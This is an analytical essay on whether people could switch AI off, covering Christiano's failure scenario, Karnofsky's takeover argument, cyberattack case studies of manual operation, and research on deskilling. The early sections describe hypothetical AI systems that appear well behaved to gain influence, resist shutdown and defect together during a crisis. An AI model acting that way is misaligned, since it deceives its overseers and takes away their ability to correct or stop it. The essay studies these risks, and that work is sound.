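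In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano gives a reason why the serious failure might come after the fallback has gone. Christiano works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. His scenario describes what could happen if that attempt fails, though he wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

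Developers train AI by searching through enormous numbers of possible systems and keeping those that perform well. Some of these systems might, by accident, be disposed to increase their own influence. They would perform well too, because systems that do good work are given more work and more authority. Choosing systems that seem well behaved does not remove the problem, since seeming well behaved is then the best way to gain influence. Christiano considers it very plausible that such systems would arise by default, though he does not know how often. He also sees some reason for hope, because developers improve systems in small steps and might arrive at one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

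At first, influence-seeking systems provide useful services, earn money for their owners and give policy advice that seems reasonable, so people consult them more widely. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists being shut down. People deal with each incident as it comes.

Most people would understand by then that there was some danger, but would find it hard to say how much, and the remedies might be expensive. A medium-sized disaster could persuade them to pay, but Christiano claims they may never have one, because they are good at stopping small failures before they grow. Every successful repair makes the systems look safer and encourages people to rely on them for more tasks.

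Eventually, he argues, society reaches a point where it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, and this changes the incentives of influence-seeking systems. Before that point, a system that defected would probably lose its influence, because people would shut it down and replace it. Afterwards, if many systems defected together, people could not replace them, and the systems might end up with more influence than if they had kept cooperating. Their behaviour could therefore change abruptly without any change in their aims.

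Christiano expects such a catastrophe to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery is already difficult. A few systems go wrong, the disturbance puts others in situations unlike those they were trained for, and they fail too, while frightened people make things worse. A society that could recover in normal times might therefore be unable to during a crisis. The service in the earlier hypothetical could survive for 50 days. If a war doubled recovery time from 30 days to 60, its replacement would arrive ten days too late, even though nobody's skills had declined.

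He also describes a version without any visible breakdown, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that the automated institutions under them ignore it.

Christiano concedes that people could prevent this. He finds it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand such a failure "without an explicit large-scale effort" to reduce their dependence on brittle machines, and he adds that the effort "might itself be very expensive". He does not estimate the cost, and if the medium-sized warning never comes, few voters or shareholders will be eager to pay it.

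### Would the systems really defect together?

In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the claim about incentives, arguing that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police one another and strengthen society's defences. He compared this to the world's political leaders. The world may already be unable to recover if they all launch coups at once, but that does not make simultaneous coups likely. The leaders would need strong ways to coordinate and to bind one another to a deal that still held after the catastrophe.

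Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that influential systems might still gain more from a catastrophe than from working within the rules, especially if they expected humans to take their influence back. He also doubted that the systems would need such strong coordination. In China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power for themselves without any grand agreement. Dai suggested that world leaders refrain from simultaneous coups mostly because they do not see what they would gain.

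Ngo then narrowed the question to whether a group of systems could coordinate to cause a catastrophe, and benefit from it, while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. When Dai asked whether AI would eventually reach that threshold if the alignment problem remained unsolved, Ngo answered "Probably", but said he was very uncertain. He thought it would depend on things like whether attack is easier than defence and how many of the powerful systems are mostly aligned.

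Ngo's objection still applies to systems with different developers and different aims, but it is weaker for systems that are copies of one model or descend from a common source. World leaders have to negotiate, but a thousand copies of the same program might react to the same event in the same way without communicating. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that using several AI safety techniques helps only to the extent that they fail under different conditions. An AI that polices another AI offers little protection if the same circumstances lead both to defect. Christiano anticipates part of this difficulty in his post, where he expects automated overseers to face the same pressure towards influence-seeking as the systems they watch.

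Even if Ngo is entirely right, he has answered only the claim that the systems would deliberately cause a catastrophe. A society without a fallback would be in danger even if that claim were false, because a shared software fault or a government decision to switch the systems off could stop many of them at once. The comparison with world leaders does not address this danger, since neither kind of shutdown requires the systems to conspire.

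Another reader went back to the post looking for examples and found it "all very vague". Christiano had not distinguished shocks from which society could recover from those it could not. The reader wanted to know whether AI would have to control the military or only basic infrastructure, and how well AI systems would have to cooperate to stop humans from dealing with them one by one. The reader came to think the scenario less likely. Elsewhere in the comments, Christiano had said that he counted control of the military as a central example of influence. That clarifies what he had in mind, but it doesn't establish what a catastrophe would require.

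This complaint is still largely valid. Christiano later wrote *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he presented as the latest in a series of gradually improving stories. A better story helps readers imagine the failure, but they would need figures for particular services, such as survival time and recovery time, to know whether a society has passed the point of no return. In the earlier example with a 30-day recovery, the service passes that point when manual capacity falls from 0.28 to 0.26, and its customers would notice nothing on an ordinary day.

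Missing the deadline for one service would fall far short of an unrecoverable shock. Neighbouring regions might send help, and people might improvise or rebuild after terrible losses. Christiano's argument requires many services to fail together and stay down longer than the people who depend on them can cope without them. He makes a good case that the danger could grow without a clear warning, but his case for how close society is to that danger is much weaker.

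### Who would agree to the switch-off?

Dependence on an AI system can prevent people from switching it off even where manual operation would keep everyone alive. The researcher who answered the British Foreign Office's question about unplugging AI listed dependence among six properties that make a system hard to unplug. He compared it to an organisation being "too big to fail", because removing the system would damage other things that people value. People whose income, comfort or medical care depends on the system would have a reason to oppose unplugging it, so he asked who the "we" in "we could unplug it" is supposed to be.

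The harms of a switch-off would fall on different people, although the earlier comparison of C with L treated it as one decision by somebody who weighs every harm. A patient whose treatment depends on an AI system would suffer much of the harm immediately, in return for a small reduction in a risk shared by everyone. Agreement would be hardest where the evidence of danger was ambiguous. The researcher also expected emotional dependence, and misplaced concern for the welfare of AI systems, to produce perhaps as much early resistance as economic dependence.

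One reader of his account predicted that switching off such systems would become unthinkable, even if everyone agreed that they carried a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. With roughly eight billion people alive, that risk equals an expected loss of about 80 million lives. Defenders could justify leaving the systems on only if they expected a switch-off to kill more people than that. Unless people depended on the systems that heavily, refusing to switch them off would be a failure of collective decision-making, with every group protecting the service it relied on.

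In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discusses the objection that people could unplug the servers if AI systems caused trouble. He accepts that this would make a takeover harder but is not much reassured. He expects the economic gains from AI to lead people to create enormous numbers of systems and use them throughout the economy, in some cases to control robots and weapons. To illustrate the possible numbers, he assumes that training a first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running around 300 million copies for a year.

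He guesses that people would see some warning signs, but that scattered incidents would not persuade the whole world to stop using AI. He notes that civil wars and revolutions can turn from quiet to fighting quickly once people see a chance of success. Most of his reply concerns resistance, since he expects hostile systems to find places to run where people cannot shut them down. Dependence comes in later. People could shut down any AI they noticed working for the other side, but might then struggle to get any use out of their servers and AI-controlled robots, which would leave them fighting without much of their own economy.

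Karnofsky assumes that the systems coordinate against humanity and offers no independent evidence that they would. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively objects that his picture of hundreds of millions of AIs turning on their employer leaves out geopolitics and the general messiness of events. The criticism is fair, because rival governments might run systems that do not cooperate with one another, which would make a joint attack less likely. But rivalry would make a government more reluctant to switch off its own AI. Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily.

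The most recent treatment, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), depends less on hostile AI than earlier ones. Sienicki and Sienicki write that the simple shutdown argument works when people can identify the dangerous activity in time, locate it in components they can reach, and stop it without creating an even greater hazard. They accept that all three conditions can hold. But an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system while finding it increasingly hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative. They therefore give more weight to whether people could reverse a delegation in practice than to whether they retain the right to do so.

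Sienicki and Sienicki write the capacity to intervene as a function of six variables, which largely overlap with the earlier premises about noticing the problem, reaching the system and having a fallback. They do not specify the function or measure any of the variables, so the notation works as a checklist. One item is easy to get wrong, because extra copies of an AI system may keep a service running when one copy breaks down, but they don't help if people need to stop the AI itself. They also give responders more to find and shut down.

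Sienicki and Sienicki do not think the fallback must disappear. Retained expertise, independent systems and tested changeover procedures can all make a switch-off less damaging, but they have to be paid for even in years when they aren't used.

### Why nobody might notice the loss

A hypothetical water company spends $1 million a year to keep a crew trained in manual operation and to stock spare controllers. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that it will need them. If it needed them and didn't have them, it would lose $40 million and its customers another $200 million. The expected benefit to the company is $400,000 a year, less than half the cost, so a manager who considers only the company's accounts will cut the crew. With customers' losses included, the expected benefit is $2.4 million a year, so the cut is bad for society.

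The manager will probably never find this out. At a 1 per cent chance a year, about 82 per cent of companies that cut their crews would go 20 years without needing them. They would record a saving every year and no corresponding loss. A competitor that kept its crew would have higher costs and, for most of that time, no visible benefit.

Aviation provides an example of a weakness that appears only in an emergency. The New Atlantis discusses two crashes that Carr uses to argue that pilots increasingly depend on automation. American investigators found a serious breakdown in the crew's monitoring in one crash, and French investigators described a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation" in the other. Carr observes that the autopilot, once used to relieve pilots of heavy workloads, is now the aircraft's primary controller. Two accidents cannot show how common the weakness is, but an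 airline might miss it because thousands of uneventful flights reveal very little about how a crew would cope without automation.

An industry could learn from failures at individual companies if they did not all fail together. Suppose twenty water companies have cut their crews, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of needing one. The chance that at least one company needs its missing crew within ten years is about 87 per cent, and the others could then reconsider. If all twenty use the same AI supplier and can lose the service only at the same moment, the chance of a failure in ten years falls to just under 10 per cent, but it would hit every company on the same day. There might therefore be no medium-sized warning, even if no AI system sought influence and nobody was especially good at fixing small failures.

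Automated backups can also hide the loss of manual skills. If a second AI system takes over whenever the first has a fault, customers get better service, but staff lose the short interruptions that would have let them practise and shown managers how much staff could do by hand.

Companies may also rely on the same outside help. Ten of them might name the same contractor in their emergency plans, though it might have only enough skilled people to run one waterworks by hand. Each plan would work if only one company lost its AI, but if all ten did, the contractor could help only one of them. No one reading a single plan would see the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki warn more broadly of common-cause failure among safeguards that share communications, infrastructure or institutions. They add that a society can keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to get them where people need them.

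Even a company that keeps staff who can work manually depends on other organizations being able to do the same. As The Society Pages recounts, the philosopher Langdon Winner described advanced technologies as a "chain of reciprocal dependency", in which a car is of little use without roads, fuel and traffic control. Manual operation depends on a similar chain. A hospital whose doctors can write prescriptions on paper still needs a pharmacy that can fill them and a wholesaler that can take an order by telephone. If the wholesaler stops taking telephone orders, the hospital's training in manual work becomes less useful, and the hospital has one more reason to stop paying for it.

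AI suppliers have little reason to preserve the manual fallback. The researcher who spoke to the Foreign Office said that developers competing for market share have an incentive to make customers depend on their systems. A customer who could return to manual operation next week can more easily refuse a price rise.

Some pressures favour keeping the fallback. The water company in the example would recover the cost of its crew if the yearly chance of needing it rose above 2.5 per cent, since 2.5 per cent of $40 million is $1 million. Cyberattacks and ordinary outages could well push the chance that high, and a regulator could make the company liable for some of its customers' losses. Frequent small interruptions would therefore help to preserve the fallback. If the supplier then became reliable enough that interruptions were rare, the company would again save money by letting the crew go.

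## Could people still do the work by hand?

Organisations that suddenly lose their computers provide the best evidence on manual operation, because their staff have to work by hand whether or not anyone planned for it. In the best-documented cases, attackers caused the loss and the computers ran ordinary software, not AI, but the staff faced much the same problem as they would if AI were switched off.

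### What happened when the computers stopped

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and used them to open circuit breakers. At least 27 substations went offline and about 225,000 customers lost power, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). (SANS trains cybersecurity specialists, and E-ISAC shares security information among North American electricity companies.) The attackers also tried to slow the repair by erasing workstations and servers and ruining the devices that carry commands from the control room to the substations. Without those devices, even an operator with a working screen could not have closed a breaker from the control room.

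Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. SANS reports that power returned everywhere within three to six hours. But two months later, the US Department of Homeland Security found that the distributors were still running their networks under constraints.

This success relied on breakers that a person could close by hand, and on enough staff who knew how to do it safely. SANS praised the staff but warned that utilities with more automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks this way. The task was also fairly narrow. A distribution network without its control system will usually keep supplying power until a breaker's position changes, so the staff mainly had to put the breakers back as they were. The attack was on local distribution, and nobody had to work out by hand how much each power station should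 generate, as people would if an AI dispatcher were switched off.

On 19 March 2019 the aluminium company Norsk Hydro discovered ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, and shut down its network and servers to stop it spreading. The attack affected all 35,000 employees in 40 countries and cost the company nearly $71 million, according to Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*. For the first few days the whole workforce used pen and paper. Workers at some plants ran the machines manually, and retired employees who remembered the paper system volunteered to come back.

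Norsk Hydro published figures for its output, which few victims of cyber attacks do. Two days after the attack, it said its Extruded Solutions division, which makes aluminium components for carmakers, builders and others, was running at about 50 per cent of normal capacity. Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019) gave 70 to 80 per cent for most of the division, and its *Update on cyber attack March 28* gave 80 to 85 per cent. By 5 April the main units averaged around 90 per cent, though the company said they still needed many workarounds. The Building Systems unit was almost at a standstill after a week, and reached 40 to 50 per cent two days later. The smelters kept running normally, with more manual work.

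The 50 per cent figure is probably closest to the division's manual capacity, because the later figures include the benefit of restored computers. It is approximate, since some plants were still restarting at the time. Hydro was also using stock to keep supplying customers, as the survival-time formula assumes.

Having information on paper made a large difference to how well a site coped. *Ransomware taught key lessons*, a feature by Havtil, a Norwegian safety regulator, reports that Hydro's plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium was more or less unaffected because a sales manager who distrusted the IT system printed all the orders every Monday and put them in a ring binder. The attack came on a Tuesday, so the printouts were a day old. Norsk Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* adds that a team in Hamburg had printed lists of 16,000 spare parts months earlier,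 and that British technical staff drew plans with pencil and ruler and faxed them. These are a company's favourable stories about its own staff. It had less reason to publicise the sites where nobody had printed anything, but the Building Systems figures suggest that there were some.

Ireland's experience in 2021 is closer to a deliberate switch-off. On 14 May, the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health care through 54 acute hospitals and about 4,000 sites, found that criminals had locked many of its systems, and it switched off all its IT. Staff immediately lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked telephones, and many went back to pen and paper. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, found that recovery took more than four months. The HSE had prepared for storms, pandemics, serious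 accidents and terrorism, but had always assumed that its own infrastructure would keep working.

How much care continued depended on the service. Outpatient clinics normally saw up to 14,000 people a day but could see only about half that number after the attack, according to Irish Examiner's *Outpatient appointments at just 50% of normal levels due to cyberattack*. At Children's Health Ireland, inpatient activity fell by 40 per cent in May and 28 per cent in June, as Medical Independent (2021) reported from board minutes. The attack came almost halfway through May, so the fall that followed it was steeper than the monthly figure suggests. If the first 13 days were normal, activity over the remaining 18 fell by nearly 70 per cent. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Concern grows in Ireland over fallout from cyberattack*, two doctors disagree about radiology. One says that laboratories and radiology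 managed only about 5 per cent of normal activity for three to four weeks. The other insists that radiology could not have fallen so far, because every department found workarounds for critical services.

The UL Hospitals group cancelled about 10,000 appointments and procedures but kept its emergency and time-critical services open, according to the records of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2021). Those hospitals met the standard set at the start, which allows a hospital to postpone routine work if its emergency department stays open. Radiotherapy did not meet it, at least for the first few days. All five public centres stopped treating patients, because the machine that delivers the radiation needs a computer to send it each patient's treatment plan. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) describes staff who could not tell which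 patients were partway through treatment. They appealed through the national media for patients to phone, asked callers how many sessions they had received, and searched confidential-waste containers for notes.

The attack interrupted treatment for 513 radiotherapy patients. Private hospitals took emergency cases. All five public centres had restarted by 30 May, but they were working at half capacity in early June. Even skilled staff could not have made up the lost capacity, because nobody can aim a modern radiotherapy beam by hand. Some industrial plants also have no manual mode.

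Chemotherapy, by contrast, continued with little disruption. Ireland had not yet introduced electronic prescribing for it nationwide, so doctors and pharmacists were still using the paper methods that staff elsewhere were trying to remember. PwC said the parts of the health service that relied on paper records were arguably best equipped to keep treating patients. It also took this as a sign of how much the service needed to modernise, and wanted resilience built into the new systems. If the HSE modernised without that resilience, fewer departments would be able to carry on during the next attack.

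Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023), in *A resilient workforce*, interviewed 36 health workers in focus groups about a cyberattack. Many of the workers' colleagues had never kept records on paper, and more experienced staff had to train them. Some backup systems held basic patient data from only the previous 7 to 15 days, which soon became useless because the outage lasted months. One clinician described working days of 16 hours or more at the start, and participants thought the attack had put more stress on staff than the whole of the Covid-19 pandemic. Staff who were already short of time also had to type the paper records into the restored computers, and five teams at UL Hospitals were still doing this two months after the attack.

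The most recent case was much milder. On 14 March 2026, staff at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, found a ransomware message on a server and unplugged it, according to DysruptionHub's *Minot water plant ransomware incident forces manual operations in North Dakota* (2026). StateScoop's *Water treatment plant in North Dakota suffered ransomware attack* reports that they read the gauges themselves for about 16 hours, until they could install a replacement server. In The Record's *North Dakota water treatment plant reports March ransomware attack*, city officials said the plant kept operating and the water stayed safe throughout. Minot seems to have kept its full output, but it needed only gauges that people could read, pumps that still ran and one replacement server.

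To run a plant by hand, people need working equipment as well as gauge readings. In July 2026 a cyberattack targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes an operator in the small town of Braham who arrived on a Monday morning and found the treatment plant's pump not working, which threatened the water supply to homes.

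### What the staff still had

These cases are good evidence that organisations can do more by hand than their plans suggest. They are weaker evidence that people could take over from AI, because the people involved had lost their records and controls but were still used to making the decisions themselves. An Irish oncologist without a computer still knew which treatment she would have chosen. If an AI system had been choosing treatments for ten years, she might have been out of practice at choosing them, as well as without her records.

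Missing information can be enough to stop the work, however skilled the staff are. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of cases around the world, describes a French hospital that cancelled operations after an attack disabled its digital tracing of sterilised instruments. The surgeons could presumably operate as well as before, but staff could not verify which instruments were safe to use.

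The organisations also relied on others that were working normally. When a cyberattack disabled the computers of the Hillel Yaffe Medical Center in Israel, ambulance services took patients with mild and moderate injuries elsewhere where they could, and the hospital stopped all procedures except life-saving ones, according to *When all computers shut down*. Irish radiotherapy patients went to private clinics that the attack there had not affected. Such help makes a hospital seem more able to work manually than it is, because staff have less to do by hand. If every hospital in the region lost the same AI system on the same day, ambulances could not take patients to an unaffected hospital nearby.

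Paper and hand-operated equipment survived in these organisations partly by design and partly by luck. Norwegian rules required Hydro's hydropower plants to keep their systems separate from the company's IT, and the plants escaped the attack. The ring binder in Belgium existed because one manager distrusted computers. Paper survived in Irish chemotherapy because electronic prescribing was late, not because anyone had planned for a cyberattack.

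### Do the skills last?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to weaken the skills of the people who are supposed to take over from it, which she called one of the ironies of automation. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave an operator to watch the machine and step in when it cannot handle a situation. But operators keep their skills by using them, and an automated plant gives them little chance to do so. After years of watching screens, a former expert may perform like a beginner.

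Bainbridge added that taking over is harder than the operator's old work. People usually have to step in because something has gone wrong, so they need more than ordinary skill. They also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Operators build this up gradually when they control the process by hand, and may not have it if they have only been watching. She pointed out that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned to run them manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. A very reliable system would need the greatest investment in training, because its operators would have the least practice.

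Her argument does not cover how quickly people lose a skill, or which skills they lose. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They graded the pilots on routine and unusual flights with varying levels of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) summarises research on pilots and reports that 38 to 44 per cent failed basic tests of situational awareness.

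Closing a breaker or reading a gauge is a practical skill like those the pilots kept, while electricity dispatch mostly involves keeping track of what is happening and deciding what to do next. AI is also more likely than earlier automation to take over that second kind of work. However, the experiment compared different skills at one time and did not follow pilots over the years, so it does not measure how much skill any pilot had lost.

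During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera passes. Budzyń and colleagues, in a 2025 study in a Lancet journal, made a before-and-after comparison at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes this as the only study it found with direct evidence of deskilling.

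The Polish researchers counted only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648. The fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth, remained after statistical adjustment for other factors. But the researchers did not assign the procedures at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. Detection may also have been declining for some other reason, and three months is a short time for experts to lose that much skill.

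A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
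|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Once it was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Testing the same doctors again without AI makes this a stronger design for the question. But the results do not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of a little over two. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase. The trial also did not count very small polyps, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so doctors could have become worse at spotting tiny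 growths without this appearing in the Norwegian figures.

Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. People who learn with AI from the start may respond differently, though not necessarily for the worse. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent colonoscopies of endoscopists who had trained with and without AI, and concluded that training with AI had improved them. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so it is weak evidence at most. Still, beginners could plausibly learn what polyps look like from a tool that points them out.

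According to Park and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that school students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 during four 90-minute sessions scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints without direct answers removed the deficit. The students with unrestricted access had probably failed to learn the material rather than forgotten it, but an employer who needed them to work by hand would notice little difference.

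It therefore seems to matter a lot whether people keep doing the work themselves. The colonoscopists still steered the camera and inspected the bowel while the AI pointed things out, and two of the three studies found no harm. An AI that plans a hospital's operating schedule leaves the scheduler nothing to practise on. None of these studies followed people who had handed over a task completely for ten years, which is roughly the situation critics of the switch-off argument have in mind.

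### A model of growing dependence

Park and colleagues try to fill this gap with a mathematical model. It follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is human capability, and D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. Capability changes according to

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning, which is faster when people do more of the work themselves (1 − D) and already have some capability to build on (H + ε). The researchers set ε at 0.01 to represent the ability to relearn from almost nothing through education or training. The second part represents forgetting, which increases as people delegate more. In a second equation, delegation rises when the AI's capability, K, exceeds H. That equation also includes social pressure to do what everyone else is doing.

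When K is below 1, these equations have two stable outcomes. People either delegate nothing and keep their full capability, or delegate everything and lose almost all of it. To see which outcome would prevail, Park and colleagues ran simulations of 100 individuals at a range of values for K. When K was below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It was 0.594 at K = 0.85, but only 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Park and colleagues call this steep drop a critical threshold and place it at a K of about 0.85.

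If this were right, a small improvement in an AI system could cause a large and sudden loss of manual capacity. The researchers divide AI test scores by those of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025, so AI has already passed the threshold. The measure is very crude, since passing a bar exam, for example, is only a small part of being a lawyer. Park and colleagues describe their values as upper bounds.

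The threshold follows from the form of the equations and the settings of the simulation, and nobody has observed one. In the equations alone, the stable state of full human capability disappears only at K = 1. In the simulations it disappears earlier, because random variation pushes individuals into dependence. Changing the settings moved the threshold only within the range 0.82 to 0.92, which shows that the result is stable within the model but not that the model is correct. Park and colleagues write that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the existence of a threshold, which they regard as a hypothesis.

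Even the evidence for the rates is thin. The researchers set each rate to reproduce a single figure from a single field, so the model was almost certain to fit. For endoscopists they used the Polish study, which gave a rate at which a doctor who delegated everything would lose half their skill in about 35 weeks. The Norwegian trial would have given a rate close to zero. For pilots they assumed that nearly everyone could once have passed the tests, and treated a 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent loss of capability over 20 years of flying, which gives a half-life of about 29 years. Piloting skill may really fade that much more slowly, but the two figures measure such different things that comparing them means little.

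They also fitted the model to the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. It matched the scores closely with only three adjustable numbers. But schools and populations changed in many other ways over those years, and the researchers accept that the match does not establish a cause. Having the internet at home is also very different from having a machine do one's mathematics.

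Park and colleagues write that a society which delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. This is their model's most alarming result for anyone who hopes to switch AI off. Switching it off sets D to zero, because there is nothing left to delegate to. The learning equation then produces an S-shaped curve, on which a population that starts from zero takes about 4.6/α units of time to regain half of its full capability. With α = 0.013, the value from the mathematics scores, this comes to about 350 units. If the unit is a year, this figure cannot describe how people learn, since children who start school knowing almost no mathematics are ready for these tests after about ten years. The fitted α describes slow drift in national averages.

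Recovery time also depends on the starting value, ε. In the researchers' own tests, recovery took 77.8 units of time with ε at 0.01 but only 28 with ε at 0.25. They interpret a high ε as a society that has kept its training programmes, written instructions and apprenticeships. The retired employees at Norsk Hydro and the experienced nurses and clerks in Ireland served the same purpose, and they taught others to keep records on paper in a matter of days.

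Retraining would do little to help a service with a survival time of a few weeks, because it can take years to train a pilot or a grid dispatcher. Staff will have to rely mostly on the skills they have on the day of the switch-off, so regular practice beforehand matters more than the speed of recovery afterwards.

Park and colleagues simulated such practice by requiring people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI, with K at 0.9. The last column of the table below applies their results to the earlier hypothetical service, which needs 60 per cent of normal output and has ten days' stock. This optimistically assumes that manual capacity equals average human capability.

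| Tasks done without AI | Capability in the simulation | Survival time of the hypothetical service |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 | 23 days |
| 10% | 0.218 | 26 days |
| 20% | 0.305 | 34 days |
| 30% | 0.418 | 55 days |
| 40% | 0.528 | 139 days |

People who do 20 per cent of tasks by hand, or one day in a five-day week, have 92 per cent more capability than they otherwise would. Park and colleagues emphasise this figure, but the improvement is from a very low base, and the resulting capability of 0.305 is still less than a third of the maximum. For the hypothetical service, that would be just enough to survive a 30-day recovery.

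Unplanned failures had a similar effect. Capability settled at 0.127 when the AI was always available and at 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. These numbers come from the simulation, so an employer should not treat 20 per cent as a safe level. The direction of the effect is much more believable than its size, because it agrees with Bainbridge's reasoning and with the results of the students who did better when the AI left them some of the work.

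### Are there enough people?

Even if staff still know how to do the work by hand, there may be too few of them to do it. In Ukraine and Ireland, the staff who had to work by hand were already employed, because the computers had helped them without replacing them. Some Irish care workers even found they had more time to sit and talk with residents once the computers were off. We can therefore learn little from these cases about an organisation that has used AI to reduce its staff.

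A hypothetical medical wholesaler once needed 100 people to plan and fill its orders by hand. It now needs 20, who supervise an AI system. If all 20 can still do the manual work as well as they ever could, manual capacity is 20 per cent. If they work 16 hours a day instead of eight, as some Irish clinicians did, capacity is 40 per cent until they become exhausted. If half of them have forgotten how to do the job, it is 10 per cent on normal hours. With the stock and essential share used above, the wholesaler would last 25, 50 or 20 days respectively. Refresher training for those 20 people could not raise capacity to the 60 per cent the wholesaler needs.

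Business growth makes the shortfall worse. If the wholesaler has doubled its sales since it introduced the AI, the original 100 people could fill only half of today's orders, and the remaining 20 could fill only a tenth. Organisations that automate successfully tend to grow, so comparing current staff with the number the job used to take may understate the shortfall.

The wholesaler could bring in other people. Paper record-keeping spread quickly through Irish hospitals because the learners were already trained health workers who understood what they were writing down. A newcomer to the wholesaler would have to learn the work itself, and the experienced staff who taught it would have less time to fill orders. A few experts can therefore add to their number only if they have suitable people to teach and the stock lasts until those people can help.

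Over a longer period, the ability to work by hand also depends on training new experts. People usually learn a trade by doing its simpler tasks under supervision. Those tasks may be the easiest to give to AI, and an employer that no longer needs juniors to do them has less reason to hire juniors. It might keep its experienced staff for years and see no decline in their ability while nobody learns to replace them. An employer that still hires juniors has a milder form of the problem if they learn only to check the AI's work.

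In Park and colleagues' simulation, newcomers replace 2 per cent of the population in every period and start with its current average capability, so each generation begins a little lower than the last. That starting level is an assumption, and a good school could break the pattern. When they gave all newcomers a fixed capability of 0.5, the population still became dependent, but more slowly. They also considered the hopeful view that people whose work AI takes over will get better at something else. In their model this can raise total capability slightly, but only until AI can do the other task too.

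Retired staff can delay the loss of manual skills. Suppose people work from age 20 to 60, staff are spread evenly across those ages, and an organisation stops teaching manual work today. After 20 years, half of its workforce will have learned the job by hand. If it can also call on people up to ten years into retirement, it will have enough experienced people to match its whole workforce for the first ten years, and three-quarters of it after 20. After 50 years it will have none. The retired volunteers would be between 60 and 70, and those still employed might be long out of practice.

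## Would there be enough working machines and spare parts?

Even skilled staff need working equipment, and a replacement system needs a computer to run on. An orderly switch-off need not cause a shortage of either. If a company withdraws a chatbot because it gives bad advice, the company can run other software on the same servers. Hardware becomes a problem when people suspect that the AI has tampered with other machines, or when a cyberattack accompanies the switch-off.

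Hostile software can wipe a computer's disk, which leaves the electronics intact but useless until somebody reinstalls the software. It can also corrupt an industrial controller's built-in software so that the device no longer starts, or change the password to lock the owner out. People may also set aside working machines because nobody can be sure they are safe to use.

Machines that might have been tampered with could easily outnumber the damaged ones. Suppose an attacker has tampered with 500 of a firm's 50,000 computers, and a scan finds 95 per cent of the 500. The other 25 could undo the repair, and nobody knows which they are, so a cautious firm would rebuild all 50,000. A wide switch-off of AI would free many servers in data centres, but people would probably trust those machines least.

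### How Maersk rebuilt its computers

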